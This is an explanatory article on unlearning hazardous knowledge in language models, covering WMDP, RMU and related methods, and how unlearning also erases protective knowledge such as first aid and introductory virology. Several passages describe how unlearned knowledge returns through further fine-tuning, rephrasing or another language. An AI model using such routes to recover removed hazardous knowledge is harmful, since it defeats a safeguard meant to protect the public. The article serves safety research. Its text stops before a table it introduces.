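# Protecting safety knowledge when hazardous knowledge is unlearned

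## What unlearning removes and what has to survive it

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and in doing so absorbs much of the knowledge in it. That knowledge is stored in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some of it is dangerous, such as how to make a pathogen more harmful. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses a specified body of knowledge, without training it again from scratch. The same change can also unintentionally remove other knowledge (collateral loss), including what people need to prevent, recognise and treat the harms that worried the developer.

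The idea of unlearning comes from privacy law, where a person may demand that a company delete their data, and success has an exact meaning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define unlearning as removing the influence of a precisely specified set of training examples, so that the result is nearly indistinguishable from a model trained without them. They want to reserve the word for that. Hazardous knowledge fits this definition poorly because someone must first decide which knowledge is hazardous. For example, they ask whether a model that unlearns bomb-making should lose only the step-by-step instructions or the broadly relevant chemistry as well.

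Under the retraining standard, unlearning has to remove whatever a model trained without the documents would lack, however useful it is. A developer who removes hazards wants to keep the useful part, and so has to specify it and test for it. Safety researchers mostly use "unlearning" in a wider sense that includes this selective removal.

### Why developers consider removal at all

Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this leaves the hazardous knowledge in place. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain why this worries people who publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Users can remove external safeguards, and the knowledge is still encoded in the model. Unlearning, if it worked, would leave no hazardous knowledge for them to recover.

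Common methods probably do not get that far. One of them, RMU, scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous text. When Jin and colleagues applied it to Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from 2026, the model's score on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, fell from 83.2% to 44.1%. After they trained the model a little further on ordinary instruction data with the life-science portions removed, the score rose to 78.3%. The survey *SoK* (2025) treats suppressing the output as the more pragmatic goal, since true removal often requires changing every parameter and may make the model less useful.

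### The objective, and three ways to pursue it

An unlearning run starts from a trained model and two collections of text. The forget set stands for the knowledge to remove, and the retain set serves to hold the rest of the model in place while the parameters move. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write the task as a single minimisation:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\ell_f(y\mid x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell_r(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

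Here θ is the model's parameters, x is a prompt, y is the text that follows it, D_f and D_r are the forget set and the retain set, and E is an average over the set. The forgetting loss ℓ_f falls as the model gets worse at the forget texts, and the retaining loss ℓ_r falls as it gets better at the retain texts. The weight λ sets how much retaining counts relative to forgetting. When λ is zero, nothing preserves the model's other knowledge, and when it is very large, the hazardous knowledge may be preserved too. The formula has no term for safety knowledge, which survives if the retain set happens to cover it or if the parameters that carry it happen not to change much.

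Methods differ mainly in the forgetting loss.

- **Gradient ascent** runs ordinary training backwards, adjusting the parameters so that the forget texts become less and less probable. This loss has no floor, so the push continues after the texts are already improbable, and the model can end up writing gibberish.
- **Negative preference optimisation (NPO)**, from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, treats each forget text as a bad answer and weakens the push as the text becomes less probable than it was in the original model. Its variant SimNPO, by Fan and colleagues, drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for the length of the answer.
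- **Erasure of Language Memory (ELM)**, from Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, compares the original model's predictions on a forget text when a prefix presents the writer as an expert in the subject and when it presents a novice. It then trains a small set of added weights so that the words a novice would write become more likely and the expert's words less likely.

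The damage each method does depends heavily on the test. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) taught a model facts about 200 invented authors so that others could try to make it forget a few of them. When Fan and colleagues removed 5% of the authors, gradient ascent alone cut the model's general usefulness from 0.62 (on a scale up to 1) to zero. Adding the retaining loss brought it back to 0.56, and NPO and SimNPO reached 0.57 and 0.58. The retaining term matters just as much for ELM. When Gandikota and colleagues left it out, a small model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many school and university subjects, dropped from 58.5% to 23.6%, slightly worse than guessing.

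Real biology seems harder to unlearn than facts about invented authors, perhaps because a model learns it from so many sources. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, NPO lowered Qwen3.5's score on WMDP-Bio, which tests hazardous knowledge, by only 6.8 points, from 83.2% to 76.4%. The model also lost 5 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, falling from 82.4% to 77.4%. Gradient ascent lowered the WMDP-Bio score to 25.0%, but the resulting model scored 0.0% on a set of school arithmetic problems.

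### Three kinds of knowledge to keep

If a developer makes a model unlearn how household products can give off poisonous gas, the model might also lose three other things.

*General ability* is everything far from the subject, such as splitting a restaurant bill. *Neighbouring knowledge* is harmless but shares vocabulary, facts or reasoning with the hazard, such as why bleach takes the colour out of a shirt. *Protective knowledge* is what people use to recognise, prevent, detect or treat the harm. For bleach, that would be the warning on the bottle not to mix it with other cleaners, and the advice to get into fresh air and ring a poison centre if somebody has mixed them.

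The categories overlap at the edges (plenty of ordinary chemistry is both neighbouring and protective), but they are worth keeping apart because some losses do much more harm than others, and a bad answer about the shirt only ruins a shirt. Protective knowledge is also harder to separate from hazardous knowledge than the bill or the shirt is, because the warning on the bottle contains the dangerous fact. It is dual-use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes, so even a carefully drawn boundary cannot put the whole label on one side.

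Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, raise the same problem for computer security. A model that has lost its detailed understanding of vulnerabilities might fail to identify and avoid similar ones in new contexts, so keeping a system safe may require some of the knowledge that the developer set out to remove. They report no experiment to support this argument. Jin and colleagues did measure the effect on neighbouring knowledge, by comparing losses across MMLU subjects after removing hazardous biology with REX, their own method, which moves the knowledge into added modules and then deletes the modules. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the exam but accounted for 57–75% of the fall in score, depending on the model. All the other subjects together lost between 1.2 and 2.8 points.

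General ability survived mostly intact, which they take as reassuring. But biology and health are also where one would look for protective knowledge.

### Lost, withheld or garbled

A model can fail to answer in several ways that look quite different to a user, such as someone who types that they have mixed two cleaning products and their eyes are stinging.

If the model has lost the relevant knowledge, the user gets a fluent reply that is vague or wrong, perhaps a suggestion to rinse the bucket. If the model refuses, the user at least knows to look elsewhere. If unlearning has left the model incoherent on the subject, it repeats fragments or changes to an unrelated subject, and nobody would mistake the reply for advice.

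Gandikota and colleagues print the answers that several versions of a model gave to a question about designing vaccines against two families of virus. The version with the full ELM treatment said in more or less grammatical English that one family was perhaps "alpha dominant", then that the topic sounded too dangerous to pursue. A version trained with random text in place of one ingredient said it would not discuss abortion. A third repeated one meaningless word with numbers in between. Gandikota and colleagues count fluency on erased subjects as a virtue, which they call seamlessness, and it may well be one when the question is about weapons. For someone with a protective question, such as this one about vaccines, a fluent answer from a model that has lost the knowledge is probably the worst of these outcomes, because nothing in the reply reveals the loss.

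Multiple-choice scores don't measure whether a model still writes fluently or remains useful. ELM scored 27.6% on hazardous biology without the component that keeps its prose fluent, and 29.7% with it. A lower score indicates more forgetting, so by this measure alone the version that wrote gibberish did better. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues observe that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything forgets well, in a certain sense, but is much less useful.

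A missing answer also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes three levels of unlearning. At the first, the model only stops producing the answer under standard prompts. At the second, its internal representation of the knowledge is weaker but still there. At the third, neither the output nor the internals carry any trace. The survey places most gradient-based methods, including gradient ascent, at the first level. Yoon and colleagues collect supporting evidence that rephrasing a question, asking it in another language or training the model slightly further often brings back knowledge that seemed to be gone.

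The same caution applies to knowledge that was supposed to survive. A model that fails a question about treating poisoning may still have the answer in its parameters. That doesn't help the person asking, but it could matter to the developer, since suppressed knowledge may be easier to restore than knowledge that is lost.

### Why the protect set has to stay out of training

To find out what survived, researchers need a protect set, which contains questions on knowledge that must survive and is used to test the model but never to train it. The retain set is a poor substitute because the training objective directly rewards good performance on retain texts, so a high score there mostly shows that training worked. A model might keep the ten first-aid facts in its retain set and lose a hundred others that were left out.

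Maini and colleagues faced a small version of this problem. Training on one wording of an answer can inflate the probability of that wording, so they scored a paraphrase instead. A paraphrase is not enough for a protect set, which has to test facts that the unlearning run did not use. If the retain set contains the sentence "open a window when you use bleach", then a question about ventilation and bleach tests memory for that sentence, however the question is phrased.

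The questions also have to cover knowledge close to the hazard. The TOFU benchmark tests a model on the other invented authors in the retain set, then on real authors, then on general facts about the world, each further from the authors it was trained to forget. Fan and colleagues measured how closely the words in the model's answers matched the correct answers before and after NPO, with 1 as a perfect match. The score fell from 0.91 to 0.90 for general facts and from 0.93 to 0.91 for real authors. For the other invented authors it fell from 0.98 to 0.47, even though the model was also being trained to retain them. Testing only real authors and general facts would have missed most of this loss.

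### Measuring what is left

Many of these tests use questions with four options, and a model that knows nothing at all still gets about a quarter of them right. Raw accuracy therefore overstates what survives. Retention corrects for the guessing:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{chance}}{\text{accuracy before} - \text{chance}}$$

Retention is the share of a model's above-chance score that remains after unlearning. Suppose a model scores 85% on a hypothetical protect set of 200 four-option questions about first aid for poisoning, then 55% after unlearning. Guessing alone would score about 25%, so retention is (55 − 25) / (85 − 25), or 50%. Dividing 55 by 85 gives 65%, which is too high because it counts lucky guesses as knowledge. If the model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, it scores 85% when it knows 80% of the answers and guesses a quarter of the rest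 correctly. It scores 55% when it knows 40% and guesses a quarter of the rest correctly, so it has lost half of what it knew.

If the score had fallen to 25%, the simple ratio would still be 29%, as if more than a quarter of the first-aid knowledge had survived. Retention on this test would be zero, because random guessing among four options also averages 25%, though the knowledge may still be recoverable by other means. With 200 questions, a guessing model can score anywhere from about 19% to 31% by luck, so small differences near the bottom mean little. The formula also becomes unreliable when the original model scored barely above chance, because it then divides one small, noisy number by another.

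Jin and colleagues use one minus this quantity, which is the share of above-chance accuracy that a method removed. Applying the retention formula to their Qwen3.5 scores, with chance at 25% for both tests, gives the following.

| Version of Qwen3.5 | WMDP-Bio score | Hazardous knowledge retained | MMLU score | General knowledge retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 100% | 82.4% | 100% |
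| Gradient ascent | 25.0% | 0% | 28.1% | 5% |
| NPO | 76.4% | 88% | 77.4% | 91% |
| SimNPO | 76.4% | 88% | 77.2% | 91% |
| RMU | 44.1% | 33% | 82.4% | 100% |
| REX | 32.4% | 13% | 77.2% | 91% |

In these figures, RMU appears to cause almost no loss of other knowledge. Results for the same two methods on Gemma 4, another 2026 model, are a reason to be cautious about reading the last column that way. RMU lowered Gemma 4's MMLU score from 74.3% to 70.0% and REX lowered it to 68.7%, but on the ten biology and health subjects the two versions scored only 60.4% and 59.8%. MMLU also does not sort its questions by whether the answers help prevent or treat harm, so even scores by subject do not show how much protective knowledge was lost.

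## The WMDP benchmark: three levels of hazard and the loss of virology

The WMDP-Bio scores above come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the company Scale AI convened a consortium of academics and technical consultants to write it, and published it in March 2024. Most later experiments on unlearning hazardous knowledge borrow its questions, its texts or its method of checking for side effects. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) also reported an early case of lost protective knowledge, in which a model that had unlearned hazardous biology could no longer answer introductory questions about viruses.

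The work has two main versions. The launch announcement, the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, describes 4,157 questions and an unlearning method named CUT. The revised version has 3,668 questions (1,273 on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry) and a simpler method, RMU, the name later work uses.

### Green, yellow and red

A public test of weapons knowledge could help somebody build a weapon, so the consortium sorted knowledge into three levels: green, yellow and red. Green is basic knowledge that a model should keep. Red is hazardous knowledge, which the consortium never published. Yellow is proxy knowledge, which correlates with red knowledge, is adjacent to it or is a component of it. Every WMDP question tests yellow knowledge. The consortium expects that removing yellow knowledge will also remove red knowledge, and aims to lose as little green knowledge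 as possible.

The question writers worked from models of how an attacker would proceed, and experts removed any question they thought too sensitive. For biology and chemistry, two further experts checked each question. These checks set aside 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and Li and colleagues used them to test whether removing yellow knowledge also removes red knowledge. Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. So removing yellow knowledge also removed some red knowledge, at least in biology and in this model.

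The consortium also chose to write questions mainly about offence because, it said, removing defensive knowledge, such as biosafety protocols, could block beneficial uses. That seems right as a rule for choosing what to remove, but it doesn't stop an unlearning method from removing defensive knowledge as well, and a test with few questions on defence can't detect that loss.

The rule was also hard to follow strictly. One category of the chemistry questions covers, among other things, how people are likely to respond to a release and limit the harm, which is protective knowledge. In the revised version, 228 of the biology questions come under "dual-use virology" and 271 of the computer security questions under "background knowledge". Li and colleagues measured chemistry knowledge but removed only biology and computer security knowledge, because they were unsure whether the benefit of unlearning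 chemistry would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

### How CUT and RMU work

Each layer of a model turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. CUT and RMU both change the activations in one early layer. CUT pushed the activations on hazardous text in a direction that represented a novice's understanding of the subject. Li and colleagues later found that the direction hardly mattered and that the effect came from making the activations larger, so RMU pushes them in a random direction.

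An RMU run goes like this:

1. The researchers keep a frozen copy of the original model. They choose a layer (the seventh, for Zephyr-7B) and draw a random direction *u*, which stays the same throughout.
2. They feed a passage from the forget set to the model and measure how far its activations at that layer are from a target, *c·u*. The number *c* sets how large the target is.
3. They feed a passage from the retain set to both the model and the frozen copy, and measure how far apart the two sets of activations are.
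4. They adjust the parameters of that layer and the two before it so that both distances shrink, and repeat with new passages.

In symbols, with *h*<sub>θ</sub>(*t*) for the changing model's activations at token *t*, *h*<sub>0</sub>(*t*) for those of the frozen copy, and |*x*| for the number of tokens in passage *x*:

$$L_{\text{forget}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\Big[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_\theta(t)-c\,u\rVert^2\Big]$$

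$$L_{\text{retain}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\Big[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_\theta(t)-h_0(t)\rVert^2\Big]$$

$$L=L_{\text{forget}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{retain}}$$

This has the same form as the general objective in the first section, with α in place of λ. For Zephyr-7B, *c* was 6.5 and α was 1,200. The later layers cannot process the enlarged activations, so the model's answers on the subject become incoherent.

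RMU disturbs a model's activations on text that resembles the forget set and leaves them alone on text that resembles the retain set. A first-year lecture on how vaccines work might be in neither set, so the effect on it depends on which set its activations resemble more. They are probably closer to those for a paper about viruses than to those for an encyclopaedia article on an unrelated subject, so RMU is likely to disturb them.

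The choice of retain texts therefore matters a great deal. Li and colleagues used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had also collected two retain sets closer to the hazardous subjects, one of general biology papers and one of programming texts, but RMU worked better when the retain texts clearly differed in content from the forget texts. With similar texts, the model tended to relearn the knowledge RMU was meant to remove. They released the two unused sets for use with future methods.

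Those two sets might not have protected much safety knowledge anyway. The biology set excluded papers that matched keywords from the biosecurity questions, which probably removed many papers on biosafety. For the computing set, the researchers searched for topics such as databases, operating systems and web development, and none of the search terms concerned defence against attacks.

### What Zephyr-7B lost

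On WMDP and MMLU, a model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D it assigns the highest probability. The table gives Zephyr-7B's scores before and after unlearning in both versions of the work, along with retention.

| Test | CUT, first release | Retention | RMU, revised version | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 65.5% → 29.3% | 11% | 63.7% → 31.2% | 16% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5% → 57.0% | 96% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 97% |
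| MMLU, college biology | 65.3% → 64.6% | 98% | 68.1% → 63.2% | 89% |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4% → 22.9% | 0% | 52.4% → 25.9% | 3% |
| MMLU, computer security | 63.0% → 50.0% | 66% | 65.0% → 45.0% | 50% |

After CUT, the virology score was slightly below chance, so the formula returns −8%, which the table shows as zero. Before unlearning, the model could answer roughly 37% of the virology questions, assuming it guessed on the rest. Afterwards, the test detected no virology knowledge. CUT removed a larger share of the model's introductory virology than of the hazardous biology it targeted. The model retained much more of its college biology, so the damage was concentrated close to the removed subject.

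The revised version also covers two larger models. RMU lowered Yi-34B's virology score from 57.2% to 22.3%, again below chance, and its computer security score from 84% to 46%. Mixtral-8x7B kept 37% of its above-chance score in virology, the most of the three models. It also kept slightly more of its above-chance score in hazardous biology, 18% against 11% for Yi-34B, so some of its advantage may come from weaker unlearning.

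The older methods in the comparison were worse overall than RMU. LLMU, which is based on gradient ascent, left Zephyr-7B with 89% of its above-chance score on WMDP-Bio but only 45% in virology and 60% across MMLU, so it removed much more ordinary knowledge than hazardous knowledge. SCRUB, another older method, kept 56% of virology but also nearly half of the hazardous biology. RMU was an advance in keeping distant subjects intact, though Li and colleagues acknowledged that it "unlearns too much" near the target.

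The result on the 122 private questions and the loss of virology probably both happened because the unlearning generalised beyond its training texts. Li and colleagues wanted this, so that unlearning a limited sample of texts would remove a whole area of knowledge, and they therefore trained on papers and web pages rather than the test questions. Later evidence suggests that a good score on WMDP requires a lot of generalising. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether each correct answer shared any long word with the removal texts. Only 46.1% of the computer security answers did, compared with 92.9% of the biology answers, though many of the biology matches were coincidences. It concludes that a substantial fraction of the questions depend on knowledge from outside those texts.

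A method that brings such scores down to chance has to affect knowledge well beyond what it trained on. The plan works because this effect spreads to red knowledge, such as knowledge about weapons. But nothing in RMU steers the effect away from green knowledge, such as knowledge about vaccines, so the model also loses its knowledge of virology.

### Is the virology score trustworthy?

The MMLU virology questions are unusually poor. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. Of the 100 virology questions, 57 had an error, and about a third had the wrong official answer. One official answer was to send the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. The best models scored around 60% on the full virology sample, but above 90% on the questions without errors.

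These errors probably make the loss look smaller than it was. When a question's official answer is wrong, a model that knows the right answer gets no credit, while a model that has forgotten everything and guesses gets credit a quarter of the time, so unlearning raises the score on such questions. The fall of 29.5 points under CUT therefore combines a larger fall on the sound questions with a likely small rise on the faulty ones.

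The virology questions also mix protective knowledge, such as how to recognise a pandemic, with textbook facts about viruses. The fall to chance suggests that the model lost both kinds, but a score of 40%, for example, would not have shown which kind it had kept.

### How an average hides a lost subject

Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score fell by only 1.5 points under CUT, which looks harmless. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and if each counts equally, virology contributes one fifty-seventh of the average:

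$$\frac{52.4-22.9}{57}=\frac{29.5}{57}\approx 0.52\ \text{points}$$

So if the model loses all its measurable knowledge of virology, the average falls by about half a point. A one-point fall in the average can hide a 57-point drop in one subject, for instance from 82% to 25%, the score expected from guessing.

Some researchers instead pool the questions, so subjects with more questions count for more. *ICCU* (2026), for example, pools all of the roughly 14,000 test questions. If accuracy on a hypothetical subject with 100 questions fell from 90% to 25%, the model would lose 65 correct answers, and the pooled score would fall by less than half a point. The sampling error of a score near 58% on that many questions is about 0.4 points, so a reader of the overall score could easily mistake the drop for noise.

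The loss is visible only because Li and colleagues published separate scores for virology and computer security. Reporting scores by subject requires no extra testing, since anyone who has run MMLU already has them. However, a subject's average score can still hide a loss in part of that subject.

### Who gets the unrestricted model

Li and colleagues respond to the loss partly by asking for more precise methods. For knowledge that is truly dual-use, they propose structured access, where the provider serves the unlearned model to the public through an API, an interface that lets people query a model without holding its parameters. Approved users get the original model under strict guidelines. The Center for AI Safety's examples of such users are security professionals, virology researchers and red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses). Li and colleagues argue that this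 eases the concern that unlearning will harm defenders.

It may well do so for a virology laboratory. The laboratory has an institution to vouch for it and enough need to justify the paperwork, and its staff will notice if a model's answers about viruses are useless. The provider still has to verify who its customers are and what they intend, which Li and colleagues treat as an unsolved challenge.

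But the knowledge that disappeared was introductory. Most people who can prove a professional need for the unrestricted model learned introductory virology years ago. Those who would ask a chatbot about it are more likely to be students, school nurses, or parents who have just heard about an outbreak at their child's school. Similarly, someone asking about computer security may run a small shop's website and want to know whether its login page is safe. Few of these people could pass a check designed for specialists, and fewer would think of applying. Vetting is also slow, and someone who has just mixed two cleaning products needs an answer immediately.

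Losing a model's knowledge of introductory virology is arguably acceptable for students if it makes a pandemic less likely, because they can find the material in any library. The loss is harder to justify for people who need an answer quickly or don't know that the answer they got is wrong. Whether it provides any protection also depends on how the developer releases the model.

No provider checks who uses an open-weight model. If the developer publishes only the unlearned version, honest specialists have no approved way to get the original, but publishing both means that unlearning protects nobody. An attacker can also restore the knowledge by training the unlearned model further. Li and colleagues applied the first release's method to Mistral-7B, the model from which others had built Zephyr-7B, and then trained it on the computer security forget set, after which its WMDP-Cyber performance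 recovered. They state that their method does not mitigate the risks of open-weight models. Almost nobody retrains a model, and the people who don't are the most likely to go without the lost knowledge.

### What researchers do now

The results for CUT and RMU are from 2024, on models that were small even then. Papers from 2026 still use much the same set-up. *UnlearningSoup* (September 2026) uses Zephyr-7B, with WMDP to measure forgetting and MMLU to measure retained knowledge. *EvoMU* (2026) reports overall MMLU accuracy to measure general ability. It also uses the WMDP-Bio questions as the forget set, which Li and colleagues had avoided, so a low WMDP-Bio score may partly show that the model was trained to fail those particular questions.

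General text is still a common retain set. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) uses Wikidata, a large collection of facts about the world, and checks for side effects with MMLU. This retain set protects the broad knowledge that MMLU mostly measures, so the test largely misses damage to the knowledge that the retain set leaves out.

Some researchers have followed the suggestion to use texts closer to the hazard. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, combine WikiText with related material, which for WMDP means harmless academic texts. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) takes its reference activations from WMDP's own released retain set and redirects activations while the model runs, without changing any parameters. On Zephyr-7B, this lowered the WMDP-Cyber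 score from 43.10% to 26.47% and the MMLU score only from 58.90% to 58.05%. Because the MMLU score is an average across subjects, the 0.85-point fall could come from small losses in all of them or from a 48-point fall in computer security alone.

A better check is to measure neighbouring knowledge separately. WMDP++, for instance, adds harmless questions close to the removed subject. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compare three collections of text: the forget set, adjacent text from the same field that the model should keep, and general text. For each, they measure how much unlearning changed the parameters' sensitivity, which is how strongly small adjustments to the parameters affect the model's predictions on that text. When they applied RMU to Llama-3.1-8B, sensitivity shifted by 7.05% on the forget set, 6.04% on adjacent text and 0.24% on general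 text. The margins of error for the first two figures overlap.

A large shift doesn't prove that knowledge is gone, so Ataee and Triantafillou also report perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. It rose by a factor of around ten thousand on the forget set and around a hundred on adjacent text, but did not change on general text. Testing only on general text would therefore have missed the damage to adjacent text. The virology result showed the same pattern, but in a different model and with some faulty exam questions.

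*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) is more favourable to RMU. It compares three methods at the same level of forgetting, and RMU did by far the least damage to adjacent knowledge. The two findings may be compatible, because the forgetting was mild. Loss on the forget texts had risen by 0.4, which on the usual definition means perplexity was only about one and a half times higher. RMU may do little damage to adjacent knowledge at first and much more once developers push hazardous scores down to chance.

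## Safety facts inside the material marked for removal

The damage described so far comes from methods whose effects spread beyond their forget texts. A developer can also make a mistake before training starts, by putting protective knowledge in the forget set. Even a perfectly precise method would then remove that knowledge.

The simplest example of a safety fact that includes the hazardous knowledge is the warning on a bottle of bleach. If a developer removes a model's knowledge that mixing bleach and ammonia is dangerous, the model can't give that warning, however good the unlearning method is.

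### Inseparable facts and facts that share a page

Some protective facts can't be logically separated from a hazardous one because the hazard follows from them, as with the warning not to mix bleach and ammonia. Others only appear in the same document as a hazard. For example, a paper about a hospital outbreak might have one page on how the virus became more contagious and another on how the nurses protected themselves. Neither page follows from the other, so a careful person could split the paper and put only the first page in the forget set.

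Even inseparable facts can be stated in more or less detail. "Don't mix cleaning products" reveals less than "bleach and ammonia give off a poisonous gas", which reveals less than a chemist's account of the reaction. But someone who knows only the vaguest version may not realise that a window cleaner can contain ammonia.

A forget set doesn't settle how far removal should go. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, try to fix this by defining an unlearning scope. For a task *T*, the scope of a text *x* is every text that represents the same unit of knowledge:

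$$[x]_T=\{\tilde{x} : x \sim_T \tilde{x}\}$$

A successful unlearning method makes everything in the scope very improbable and keeps the texts meant to be retained at least as probable as before. Liao and colleagues show that existing methods can fail at both on biology questions from WMDP. After NPO, a model answered an English question about the machinery of bacteria with blank lines but still revealed the knowledge in Spanish. After gradient ascent with a retaining loss, a model also lost knowledge outside the scope.

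Their set-up assumes that the knowledge to remove and the knowledge to keep don't overlap. The bleach warning breaks that assumption, because "bleach and ammonia give off a poisonous gas" and "never mix bleach and ammonia, because they give off a poisonous gas" plausibly express the same unit of knowledge. If the first is in the forget set and the second is in the retain set, the model has to make the second sentence both improbable and at least as probable as before.

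Liao and colleagues use a stronger model to write an explanation of why each forget text falls within the scope and how to reply, then train on the result. The stronger model could in principle classify a warning as harmless, but someone still has to specify what counts as harm.

### What the WMDP questions ask

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) prints ten WMDP questions that an earlier benchmark had converted from multiple choice to open-ended. One is about the minimum volume of hydrogen peroxide generally considered dangerous, and another is about why saxitoxin is toxic. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific risks, gives a similar WMDP example about the concentration at which long exposure to phosgene, a poisonous industrial gas, becomes dangerous.

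Pharmacies sell weak hydrogen peroxide as an antiseptic, and a parent whose child has drunk some needs to know whether to worry. The hydrogen peroxide question is also badly posed, because the danger depends on the strength of the solution as well as the volume. The amount that would hurt someone who swallowed it has little to do with the chemical's misuses. The phosgene question is similar, because a factory needs to know the threshold for dangerous exposure to set its alarms.

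Saxitoxin causes one form of shellfish poisoning. It stops nerves from signalling to muscles, including those used for breathing, so hospitals treat patients by supporting their breathing. Li and colleagues say they included such knowledge because somebody deploying a chemical weapon has to know how it damages health. That's true, but a doctor needs the same fact, and knowing it helps very little in obtaining the poison. Neither this question nor the one about hydrogen peroxide seems to belong in a forget set.

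Some of the other printed questions make more sense as hazards, such as why an incendiary weapon does more damage in dry weather. But two more have an obvious protective use. One is how to make a poison less toxic, and the other is about the smell of a home-made explosive, which a landlord or neighbour might need to recognise.

Li and colleagues did not train on their test questions, which are separate from the texts in the forget set, but the questions still influence what counts as success. Yoon, Hong and colleagues removed biology and computing texts, then tested models on 1,210 biology and chemistry questions and measured how closely the answers matched the original model's. On that measure, a good answer about hydrogen peroxide counts as forgotten knowledge coming back.

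The chemistry questions are also used to rate models that have not undergone unlearning. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) presents Beam's score of 62.4% on the 408 questions, compared with 78.2% for GLM-5.3, as a sign of limited hazardous capability. Some of that gap could come from differences in knowledge of ordinary chemistry. In the first release of WMDP, 130 of the 412 chemistry questions were in the largest category, "general knowledge", which covered fundamental science about the materials.

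Models can lose some of this knowledge even when nobody targets chemistry. After CUT removed knowledge of biology and computer security, Zephyr-7B's chemistry score fell from 44.2% to 40.5% and Yi-34B's from 54.4% to 50.2%. The chemistry test has few questions, so part of each fall may be noise.

### How the forget texts were chosen

The biology forget set consists of papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, that the question writers used as sources. Li and colleagues describe no further filtering. If a paper supplied one question about a virus, the forget set would therefore include everything else in that paper too, such as symptoms, vaccine results or laboratory precautions.

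The choice of subjects also involved judgements about value. Viral vectors are modified viruses that carry genes into cells, and Li and colleagues acknowledge their significant benefits for gene therapy. They still wrote 345 questions on vector research, the largest biology category in the first release. They did so because they thought wide public access to the knowledge would bring little value and could do harm, though a patient considering gene therapy might disagree.

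Li and colleagues chose the computer security texts more narrowly. They searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for terms such as "firewall bypass" and "fuzzing", then had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for how much it would help someone carry out an attack. They kept only passages that scored 9 or 10. They told the model not to count textbooks and general information that lacked enough detail to act on.

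This filter probably saved a good deal of introductory material. But it checked only whether a passage would help an attacker, so it couldn't separate attack from defence where both use the same procedure. One such procedure is fuzzing, which means feeding a program random input until something breaks. Companies fuzz their own software to find faults before an attacker does.

The filter may be one reason Zephyr-7B kept more of its knowledge of computer security than of virology after RMU, but the two subjects differ in too many other ways to be sure.

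### DUSK: five-sixths of the document should survive

To measure what happens when a text marked for removal also contains facts worth keeping, researchers need to know exactly where a model learned each fact. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) made this possible in *DUSK* ("Do Not Unlearn Shared Knowledge", published in Findings of the ACL in 2026) by inventing 120 professors.

They wrote five documents in different styles, including an interview and a list. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document also describes 12 who appear in no other. One document is the forget set and the other four are the retain set. The forget document therefore describes 72 professors, and a good method should remove the 12 who appear only there and keep the 60 who appear in every document.

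GPT-4 wrote the facts about the invented professors. At first it gave nearly 40% of the professors the graduation year 2010, so a model could have guessed the year without having learned it. Jeung and colleagues revised GPT-4's instructions four times to vary the answers.

They trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on all five documents and another on only the four to be retained. The second copy shows what perfect unlearning would look like. They then applied nine methods to the first copy and measured seven things:

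- whether the model still reproduces the forget document word for word
- whether it still knows the 12 professors found only there
- whether it still knows the 60 shared professors
- whether it still knows the professors found only in the retained documents
- how it does on six general tests, including MMLU and school arithmetic
- whether its behaviour still gives away that it trained on the forget document (privacy leakage)
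- how far its behaviour on the retained documents has drifted (retain deviation)

The last measure works by checking how familiar a text is to the model. *AUC* is the probability that a familiarity score ranks a random retained text above a random text about professors the model has never encountered. With *D<sub>r</sub>* for the retained documents and *D<sub>h</sub>* for the unseen ones:

$$\text{retain deviation}=\left|\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}}(D_r,D_h)-\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}(D_r,D_h)}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}(D_r,D_h)}\right|$$

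A value near zero means the retained documents are about as familiar to the unlearned model as to a model trained only on them.

The table gives knowledge scores out of 100. GD means the method also trains on the retain set, and KL means it keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to those of the original model. The task-vector method trains the model further on the forget document, then subtracts the resulting change from the model's parameters. TAU runs gradient ascent on the best-memorised passages before applying the task-vector method.

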